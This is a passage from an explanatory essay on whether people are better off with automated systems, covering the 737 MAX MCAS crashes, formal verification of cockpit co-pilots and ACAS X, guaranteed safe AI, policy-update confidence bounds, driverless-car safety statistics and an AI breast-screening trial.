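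| Turn off the tail's electric motor with two cutout switches | Stops MCAS for good | Also disables electric trim, so the pilots have to turn a wheel by hand |

Three crews are known to have faced this fault, all within five months. On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew with a third pilot in the cockpit used the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta. But Indonesia's accident investigators noted in their 2019 report that the crew's maintenance entries did not mention the continuous stall warning or the use of the switches. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the electric trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

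Pilots' manuals had not described MCAS. A failed sensor also set off a stall warning and false airspeed readings, which distracted pilots from the tail. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. US accident investigators reported that Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted MCAS activation had not reproduced the other warnings a failed sensor would cause.

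After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told crews to use the cutout switches if the tail moved the nose down without their command. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did so about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then the nose was already trimmed well down, and the engines were still at takeoff power. As the aircraft sped up, the air pushed harder on its tail, and the crew couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand. About two and a half minutes after the cutout, someone apparently switched the electric trim motor back on, since the recorder shows two brief nose-up corrections. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

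Investigators disagree about how much of this to attribute to the crew. Ethiopia's final report put the blame mainly on MCAS. Participating US and French investigators objected that it included too little about the crew's actions, including the failure to reduce engine power. Better flying might well have saved the aircraft, but an override that works only if the crew also corrects the tail's angle and controls the aircraft's speed during several simultaneous warnings is much weaker than a switch that simply turns off a fault.

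The right to override still improved the joint result, since the crew of October 28 would probably have crashed without it, but it was not enough to save the other two crews. When the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required changes to the machine as well as new pilot training. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the tail further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the column. These changes let a crew keep control while it is still working out what is wrong.

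### When an override counts as protection

An override protects people only if the person in charge can recognize that it is needed, act in time and leave the system in a safe state. Of the three Boeing crews, the Lion Air crew that crashed never identified the source of the problem. The Ethiopian crew identified it and used the right switches, but was left with an aircraft it couldn't control.

An override works only if the operator succeeds at every step, so the success rates multiply. If 90% of operators recognize a fault, 80% of those act soon enough, and 90% of those leave the machine in a safe state, the override works in about 65% of faults (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). If only 20% recognize the fault, this falls to about 14%, even if the switch is large and easy to reach.

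A designer must also count overrides of a machine that was working properly, as at Überlingen. Suppose that in 10,000 trips a dangerous fault occurs once and operators wrongly override a working machine twice, with one in ten of these mistakes causing an accident. If operators' overrides succeed in 65% of faults, the override prevents 0.65 accidents per 10,000 trips and causes 0.2. If they succeed in only 14%, it prevents 0.14 and still causes 0.2, so people would be safer without it. The remedy may be to make faults easier to recognize, or to require a more deliberate action to take control, like the 19-pound push in the F-16 prototype.

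These percentages have to be measured with people who don't expect the failure and who face all the alarms it would set off. A test pilot waiting for a known fault will respond faster than a crew on a routine flight. Long periods without problems also reduce alertness, so a machine that rarely fails may leave its operator less able to recognize a failure.

Existing specifications may not adequately cover the situations where control has to change hands. Mavridou and colleagues checked their categories against another 448 requirements, from 19 sources in fields such as aviation, healthcare and manufacturing. Only four concerned override or shutdown, three concerned starting or restarting the system, and one concerned recovery from failure. None required an advisory system to tell its user when it could not handle a problem. These counts may overstate the gap, because many of the sources were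 research papers, which may leave emergencies to whoever builds the final product, and because one well-written override requirement can matter more than twenty about displays.

Mavridou and colleagues recommend specifying who stabilizes the system during a failure, who diagnoses the problem and who decides what to do next. On the 737 MAX, the pilots had to do all three at once while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Auto GCAS stabilizes the aircraft before it hands back control, so the pilot can work out what happened while climbing away from the ground.

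## Proving the benefit on a model of the human and the machine

Engineers need a working system and many trials to measure how often operators override a machine successfully. Formal verification can begin earlier, when the system exists only as a design. An engineer writes a model of everything the system can do and states a property it should have. She then proves that the model has the property, or uses a computer to check every behavior the model allows.

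### Checking every case

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues designed a software co-pilot for an air taxi and verified parts of it in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021). The aircraft has three position sensors: GPS, a laser scanner and an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's own movements. The co-pilot counts a sensor as reliable if its position reading is close to that of at least one other sensor. They verified, among other properties, that there is never exactly one reliable sensor.

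Three sensors form three pairs, and each pair either agrees or doesn't, so there are eight combinations. If no pair agrees, no sensor is reliable. If one pair agrees, two sensors are reliable, and if two or three pairs agree, all three are. That covers every combination, so the property holds.

However, "reliable" here means only that a sensor agrees with another sensor. If the GPS and the laser scanner were wrong in the same way, the co-pilot would classify both as reliable and exclude the inertial unit, even if it was the only correct sensor. The property would still hold, so proving a property can't show that the engineer chose the right one.

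For larger models, engineers use a program called a model checker. If it finds a case that breaks the property, it returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps leading to the failure. Speeds and distances have infinitely many possible values, so properties that involve them usually require a general proof, like the earlier calculation for a fallback that only brakes.

Some researchers verify a machine's choices instead of the outcomes, because nobody can model the real world exactly. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, checked that a rescue robot never believes it can leave an area unless it also believes it has found someone or the area is empty. The robot may still abandon a survivor whom its sensors missed. This kind of proof rules out choices that the machine expects to be bad, but whether people benefit also depends on how accurate its beliefs are.

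### From "safe" to "better off"

Net benefit compares two systems, the person with the machine and the person without it, while a property such as "never collides" concerns only one. Fisher and colleagues came close to this comparison with unmanned aircraft, whose software must be "human equivalent" or better to win approval. They found human equivalence difficult to specify, so they instead verified the software against a few of the official Rules of the Air, such as turning right when another aircraft approaches head-on. Software can follow these rules and still fly worse than a human pilot.

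To state the comparison directly, let *x* stand for everything outside the engineer's control on one trip, such as the weather, the traffic and any faults. Let F<sub>pair</sub>(*x*) be 1 if the pair has an accident in those circumstances and 0 if not, and define F<sub>person</sub>(*x*) in the same way for the person alone. The engineer can then try to prove either of two claims:

- *In every case:* F<sub>pair</sub>(*x*) ≤ F<sub>person</sub>(*x*) for every *x*.
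- *On average:* the expected value of F<sub>pair</sub>(*x*) is no higher than that of F<sub>person</sub>(*x*).

The claim about every case is stricter and rules out counterfactual harm. To check it, the engineer puts both arrangements into one model, gives them the same *x*, and searches for a case where only the pair has an accident. Logicians call a claim like this, which compares several runs, a hyperproperty.

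If the human and machine together never have an accident, there is no need to compare them with a baseline, because no baseline can do better. Otherwise, the engineer needs to know how the same person behaves with and without the machine. If the engineer knows only that people miss between 2% and 8% of hazards alone and between 1% and 4% with the machine, these ranges can't prove a net benefit for everyone. The highest miss rate falls from 8% to 4%, but a careful person who misses 2% alone might miss 4% with the machine.

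### How much depends on the person

Suppose a driver alone misses 5% of hazards. Her new car fails to warn her of one hazard in 1,000. When it does warn her, she fails to respond 1% of the time, and automatic braking then fails 1% of the time. The braking uses the same sensors as the warning, so it does nothing about hazards the car hasn't detected. The probability that the pair fails to deal with a hazard is

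0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00015

The first term covers hazards with a warning and the second covers those without. The pair fails about 330 times less often than the driver alone. But she may come to rely on the warnings and stop watching the road as closely. If she then misses half of the hazards the car doesn't warn her about, the result rises to about 0.0006. Other changes to the assumptions have different effects:

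| Assumption | Failures per 10,000 hazards |
|---|---|
| Driver alone | 500 |
| Car and driver, original figures | 1.5 |
| Driver misses half of the hazards without a warning | 6 |
| Driver misses all hazards without a warning | 11 |
| Original figures, but braking fails whenever the driver fails to respond | 100 |

Reliance on warnings quadruples the failure rate, but even with complete reliance, the driver and the brakes together do far better than the driver alone. The assumption that they fail independently matters more. Multiplying 1% by 1% is correct only if nothing makes both fail together. An icy road, for example, might leave the driver unable to steer and the brakes unable to stop the car.

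The system also does harm in some cases, even though it passes the test on average. In the row where she misses half of the hazards without a warning, she would have missed only 5% of them if she had never had the car. At least 4.5 of the 6 failures are therefore hazards she would have dealt with alone, so the system would fail a test that required it to do no harm in any case.

All these figures are per hazard. If the car makes her confident enough to drive faster or in fog, she may meet more hazards, and the model doesn't include those extra hazards.

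### A contract for the pilot

The co-pilot study, which NASA sponsored, includes the pilot in its model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues started with crew resource management, the training that teaches airline crews to share information and decisions. They gave the pilot the final say and had the machine monitor the flight, report problems and wait for an acknowledgement. They worked through two scenarios:

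- *Unreliable sensor.* Tall buildings disturb the GPS. The co-pilot notices the discrepancy and tells the pilot, who agrees or disagrees that the sensor is unreliable.
- *Aborted landing.* The pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls off the landing. The co-pilot proposes another site and explains its reasons, and the pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives.

They then wrote an assume-guarantee contract for each part of the system. Each contract guarantees how the part will behave if its surroundings meet stated assumptions, so engineers can reason about the whole system without examining how every part works inside. The pilot's contract guarantees that she responds to every alert about an unreliable sensor. The researchers put her "requirements" in quotation marks because a pilot can't be programmed to meet them. A display can enforce some of them, for example by graying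 out the option to abort a landing when the aircraft isn't landing. Others need testing with real people in a simulator.

From these contracts, the researchers proved nine properties of the team. One is that if the aircraft is using an unreliable sensor, then the pilot rejected the alert, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier. To see why, suppose the sensor was already unreliable and a reliable one was available. The co-pilot has alerted the pilot, and her contract requires her to answer. If she agrees, the co-pilot's contract requires it to switch sensors. So if the unreliable sensor is still in use, she must have rejected the alert.

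The argument fails if the pilot doesn't respond. In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a tool that injects faults to test this on an extended version of the model. The requirement that the pilot responds failed, and so did the property about unreliable sensors. For the sensor property, the tool produced a two-step counterexample. In the first step, the sensor is unreliable, another is available and the pilot doesn't answer. In the second, the aircraft is still using the unreliable sensor. The newer co-pilot can switch sensors by itself if the pilot doesn't respond within 5 seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. Ganeriwala and colleagues tested this in a flight simulator, which can cover only some of the possible cases.

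Another of the nine properties is that the sensor must not change if the pilot disagrees with an alert. All nine therefore still hold when a pilot wrongly rejects every alert and navigates by a faulty sensor. The proof shows that the co-pilot lets the pilot override it, but it doesn't establish net benefit, because none of the properties compares the team with a pilot flying without the co-pilot.

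### Checking the software as well as the design

The contracts are useful only if the co-pilot's software satisfies them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote the software as if-then rules in a system called Soar, and built a translator that turns these rules into a model for a checker called nuXmv. They ran 24 checks on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing, covering up to 140 steps each. They also had to add the aircraft's response to its controls to the model, because without it the checker reported impossible flights in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle.

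The whole process uncovered nine errors. Five were in the co-pilot's design, two in the translation, and one each in the requirements for the co-pilot and the pilot. For example:

- The throttle rules covered values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, which let the throttle exceed its maximum.
- The co-pilot ignored the pilot's choice of a new landing site after an aborted landing.
- The co-pilot could recommend a different sensor without checking that it was reliable.

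A person reading the code might easily miss such errors. But the checking process also had errors. One variable of the wrong type made the checker confirm false properties, and the researchers noticed only because they had included properties that should fail.

The design and the software also differed. The contracts refer to a recommended sensor, which the software could not represent, so the researchers checked the closest equivalent. What they proved about the software therefore doesn't exactly match the contracts used in their proof about the human-machine team. Davis's later summary, *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that the researchers added a function that learns when a pilot wants early warnings, and proved the requirements again for the new version.

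*Beyond Human Error*, from CRUSER, a robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, states that no current method links the properties people want from a whole system to requirements engineers can verify, particularly for human-machine teams. The co-pilot study made such a link, though for only two scenarios, which suggests that the claim is too strong.

### Comparing a proof with a real collision-avoidance system

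ACAS X, the planned successor to the TCAS system involved in the Überlingen collision, also tells pilots to climb or descend. Its designers gave a computer the probabilities of different aircraft movements, a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. From these, the computer calculated a table of scores for each possible instruction. The table is too complicated to verify directly because it produces at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

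Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore worked out separately when each instruction is safe. They define a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For each instruction, they derived a safe region, which is the set of positions and speeds from which following it can't lead to a near-collision. They then proved a theorem of the form

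start in a safe region → [(advise; respond; fly)\*] no near-collision

The brackets mean the conclusion holds however the steps inside them turn out, and the star means the steps can repeat any number of times. At each repetition, the system may keep its current instruction or give another safe one. The pilot may respond in any way that meets a minimum standard. For most instructions, she must start to comply within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity.

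Suppose two aircraft are approaching head-on at the same height, and one pilot is instructed to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If she flies level for 5 seconds and then just meets the standard, she needs another 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The instruction must therefore come at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. If she takes 10 seconds to respond, as a Boeing test pilot did with a 737 MAX fault, it must come 5 seconds earlier. The full model uses a more cautious assumption, that she may accelerate downward at up to a third of gravity before she responds. A similar calculation shows that she would need about 30 seconds' notice in that worst case.

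Next, the researchers compared the safe regions with the instructions in the real table. They proved parts of the table safe, but also found counterexamples in which following the instruction could lead to a near-collision, and passed these on to the developers. In the head-on example, a table whose first instruction to climb came only 8 seconds before the aircraft met would be a counterexample, because the pilot would have gained only 36 feet by then.

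A counterexample can occur without a design mistake, as when the aircraft are already too close for any instruction to help. The 2015 analysis also rejected any instruction that wouldn't be safe if the pilot followed it forever, although ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) extended the method to accept an instruction if a later one can still correct it, and they still found conflicts with the table. Some risk may also be deliberate, because pilots would not accept a system that interrupted them too often. The proof shows where the designers accepted such a risk, but it doesn't establish whether the risk was worth taking.

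Inside a safe region, the theorem shows that the pilot and machine together have no near-collisions, so by that measure they do at least as well as the pilot alone. It assumes that the sensors are perfect, neither aircraft turns, and the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. It also assumes that the pilot complies, so it would not have covered the Tupolev's crew over Überlingen. The 2021 work on collision-avoidance games relaxed one of these assumptions by letting the other aircraft act independently, for example because its pilot is confused.

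Such proofs also now take less human work. The original took hundreds of hours, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method for automatically generating an explicit description of the safe region.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this approach to advanced AI. Russell, who proposed the provable-benefit theorem, is one of the group. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three parts:

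- *A world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are.
- *A safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- *A verifier* provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit.

The AI can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs. The specification may also include counterfactual questions and hyperproperties, so it could in principle require that people be better off with the machine than without it. Most of the examples instead set an absolute limit, such as a ban on physical harm. Like Russell's red lines, such limits don't guarantee a net benefit.

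Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an ε of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that is about 90%. This reply is sound, but the guarantee may be too weak. If people working alone succeed 95% of the time over the same period, proving net benefit requires an ε below about 1 in 20,000, and someone has to justify that figure with evidence from outside the model.

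They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. But people might not be able to extract or understand such a model. A safety proof also has to cover every relevant side effect, while a plan requires knowledge only of what helps it succeed.

Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a model these are at least explicit. The co-pilot study supports this. The pilot's duty to answer was written down, so researchers could remove it and see what failed. Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describes monitors that check whether a running system's surroundings match the assumptions in the proof. A monitor in an aircraft could record how long pilots take to respond, though it might reveal a false assumption only after the danger had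 begun.

Progress in proving theorems doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry a proof over from one version of a model to another, and uses the ACAS X theorem as an example. The pilot's reaction time is still an assumption in the ACAS X models.

People are probably the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of possible behaviors, without assigning probabilities to them, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

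This works well for the driver whose car warns her of hazards. Suppose she might ignore every warning and miss every hazard the car doesn't warn her about, but can't interfere with the automatic braking, which still fails 1% of the time. Together, she and the car then fail in at most 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001, or about 1.1%, of hazards. She fails in 5% when driving alone, so the engineer can prove a net benefit per hazard without knowing how she behaves in the new car.

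But if she can switch off the braking, the possible behaviors include always doing so and then ignoring every hazard. The worst case becomes 100%, and the proof fails. The engineer could remove the override and accept the risk of false alarms, or keep it and add an assumption about how often people use it. If the driver switches off the braking for fewer than about 4% of hazards, the pair still does better than she would alone, even if she does nothing else right. The engineer can't prove that drivers will stay below that figure and would have to measure how often real drivers use the override.

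## Measuring the benefit: driving records, trials and statistical guarantees

Researchers have to estimate how often drivers switch off automatic braking, or crash with it, from a limited number of observed trips. Unlike a proof, which covers every case its model allows, these data support only a confidence statement, which gives a range for the difference between two arrangements and how often the method used to calculate that range misses the true difference.

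Suppose the hospital with the triage system randomly assigns 4,000 patients to the nurse alone and 4,000 to the nurse and machine together, and finds the same accuracy as before, 90.8% for the nurse and 92.7% for the pair. If the hospital repeated the trial, chance would make the 1.9-point gain vary with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Subtracting 1.645 times this figure from the gain leaves a lower confidence bound of 0.9 points. A bound calculated this way exceeds the true gain in only about 5% of trials, so because it is above zero, the hospital can claim a net benefit with 95% confidence. With only 500 patients in each group, the same percentages would give a bound of −1.0 points, and the hospital couldn't make that claim.

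The 95% means that if the hospital used this method to test many systems that brought no benefit, it would wrongly accept at most about 5% of them. It is not the probability that this particular triage system helps. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 proposed systems would help, and the test recognizes 80 of those. It could also accept up to 45 of the other 900, so up to 36% of the 125 accepted systems would be useless or harmful.

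### Accepting a new version only if it is probably better

Software that learns from experience raises this problem again with every update. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and the policy's value is the expected result of following it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed that a program should replace its old policy only if

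L(new policy) ≥ V(old policy)

where L is a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value. If no new policy passes, the program reports that it has found no solution and the old one stays in use. The user chooses the acceptable error rate, δ. With a δ of 5%, each test has at most a 5% chance of accepting a policy that is worse than the old one. The user can also demand more than the old policy's value, for example to cover the cost of switching.

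The method can estimate a new policy's value before anyone has used it:

1. Set aside four-fifths of the records of past runs for the test.
2. Search the remaining fifth for the most promising new policy.
3. Reweight the test records, so that runs the new policy would have made more likely count for more.
4. Calculate the lower bound from the reweighted results and compare it with the old policy's value.

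Dividing the records matters because a program that tests two candidates on the same data has two chances to accept a bad one, so its error rate can reach 10%. A search through thousands of candidates would almost certainly find one that looked good by luck.

Suppose a car's old policy gave a warning in half of all doubtful situations, chosen at random, and the new policy would give one in 80% of them. Reweighting then counts a past situation with a warning 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 times, and one without a warning 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 times. These weights multiply over a trip. A trip with 20 doubtful situations and a warning in each would count about 12,000 times, so a single lucky trip could dominate the estimate. The method therefore needs a lot of data when the policies differ greatly or the runs are long.

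Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of calculating the bound. One makes no assumption about how the results are distributed, but is very conservative. The other two, a t-test and the bootstrap, a resampling method, need less data but can exceed the stated error rate. In a standard simulated problem, in which an underpowered car must get out of a valley, the conservative bound allowed an improvement after 900 runs, or 400 with a safeguard against overfitting. The bootstrap allowed one after as few as 50. Across all versions, the program wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on this problem, against a limit of 5%. It made no such errors in a test on a company's real advertising data.

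The guarantee has to cover more than one update. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy would never exceed 2δ, however many rounds the program ran. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to *k*δ for *k* rounds. With 20 updates tested at 5% each, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the overall chance of error to at most 5%, a developer would have to test each of the 20 updates at 0.25%.

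The old policy's value is also usually an estimate. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), which applies the rule to a driving program, compares a lower bound for the new policy with a plain estimate for the old one, so an estimate that is too low could allow a worse policy to replace the old one. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) compares the new policy's lower bound with the old policy's upper bound. Either bound can fail, so the error rate is at most 2δ. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) puts a single bound on the difference between the two policies' values. Its policy can also leave uncertain cases to the old policy.

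All these methods assume that the future will resemble the past. If the machine advises a person, this includes assuming that she will keep responding to it in the same way. A driver who stops watching the road because her car has improved breaks this assumption, and no one can tell from past records that she will.

### What the law asks of a driverless car

Lawmakers have stated the criterion for deploying automated driving but have rarely quantified it. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) considered approval justifiable only if a system promised less harm than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. This criterion requires a net benefit compared with human drivers in general. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research center, the commission regarded automated driving as an ethical imperative where it causes fewer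 accidents than people do.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for road safety in Great Britain to be better than it would be without those vehicles. Vehicles can meet one aim and miss the other. Suppose careful drivers cause 2 injuries per million miles and average drivers cause 4. Replacing average drivers with automated cars as safe as the careful drivers would halve injuries if total mileage stayed the same. But if cheap automated trips led people to travel three times as far by car, total injuries would be 50% higher than before.

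The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to apply the Act, proposes to hold automated vehicles to the standard of careful and competent drivers and no higher. It points out that this standard is already above the average, which includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard unambitious for machines that never get tired. Manufacturers replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard.

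Nobody has measured how safe a careful and competent driver is. The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions, but rejected it because trials in Britain are too small to produce significant results in the short to medium term, risk differs between types of road, and collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorize. The department proposes instead to judge driving behavior, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, in simulation, on test tracks and on roads. Dutch regulators are considering a similar approach, which would require driving good enough for entry to their training program for driving examiners.

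The Department for Transport assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will improve road safety overall. The Act requires the government to check this by publishing an assessment of the vehicles' performance every year. The draft principles say that the vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so a fall in injuries to drivers would not justify a large rise in injuries to pedestrians.

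### How many miles are enough

The difficulty with a numerical target is easy to calculate for deaths. Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, asked in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was below that of human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the rate per mile, F, is 0.0000000109.

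If a fleet has exactly this death rate, the probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − F)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough to bring this probability down to 5%, so that a fleet no safer than people would rarely achieve such a record. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 ÷ F ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. More common events need far fewer miles:

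| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

These figures are minimums because they assume a perfect record. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a fleet that really had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to show it. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

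The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. A developer who updates the software every few months collects miles from many different versions, and has to argue that the newest is at least as good as the earlier ones.

### What the crash records show

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has since driven enough miles for researchers to compare its injury rates with those of human drivers. In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. They estimated the human crash rate from police reports and mileage figures for the same cities and kinds of road, and sorted the crashes into 11 types.

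The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The Waymo cars had 96% fewer of these crashes that caused an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common. No type of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers, although there may have been too few crashes of the rare types to detect a difference.

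Waymo applies the same methods to newer data on its website. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table shows crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
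| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Overall, Waymo counts 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure compares about 3 Waymo crashes with the 58 that human drivers would have had. With a count of 3, the fleet's long-run average over this distance could be as high as 8.8 crashes, but even that would be 85% below the human figure.

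The total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't establish how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Their threshold applies to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's published results group deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate also includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its human benchmark.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, provides an outside check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, and found 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers in the same places and years. There were 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

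*Rise of the machines* also helps to explain why so many of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. A driverless car has less control over the following distance of the driver behind it than over its own.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

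Until the rules changed in 2025, companies had to report almost every crash, however minor, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged that only 22% were serious enough to count. That left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars, compared with about 200 for human drivers over the same distance. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 136 of Waymo's driverless crashes. That seems unlikely, but they admit that reading every description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

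Waymo instead raises the human injury figure, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% rather than 82%.

A simpler mistake is to confuse the number of crashes with the number of vehicles that crash. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Records for a driverless fleet count each of its vehicles that crashes, so the comparable figure is 3.3. Comparing the fleet's rate with 1.9 makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

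Results also depend on the city. IIHS found reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but its figure covers only crashes with injuries, includes later years, and gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of the city where Waymo drives most. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police.

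Streetsblog SF argues, more fundamentally, that the human driver is far too low a standard. Waymo's benchmark is the average of everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that this average shows the effect of its cars on existing traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A similar lack of mileage data prevents it from comparing its cars with taxis or other ride-hailing services, although many passengers would otherwise have used one.

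By Waymo's published rates, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an average of 3.77 for human drivers. A group of careful drivers would be safer than the cars only if their rate was below about 18% of that average. If being sober, attentive and law-abiding halved a driver's risk, the cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than those drivers. This suggests that the cars could meet the British standard, at least on the city streets where they operate. But it isn't evidence about British roads, and the draft British principles call for comparisons with drivers representative of Great Britain.

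The comparison also sets the machine alone against the person alone, so it can't show whether letting a driver override the machine would help or harm. It doesn't apply to cars that steer themselves while the driver supervises, because, as IIHS points out, bored or overly trusting drivers bring risks of their own.

### A randomized trial in breast screening

Crash comparisons for driverless cars don't assign riders at random, so the people, trips and streets being compared may differ in ways that no adjustment removes. A randomized trial avoids this problem. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, is probably the largest randomized trial to test a person and an AI system together on a medical decision.

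Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists made the final decision in both groups, and those using the software could overrule it.

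The final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026, concern interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, and they include many that screening missed. Together with the detection results that Hernström and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, they give this comparison:

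| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common, at roughly 1.5% of women in each group.

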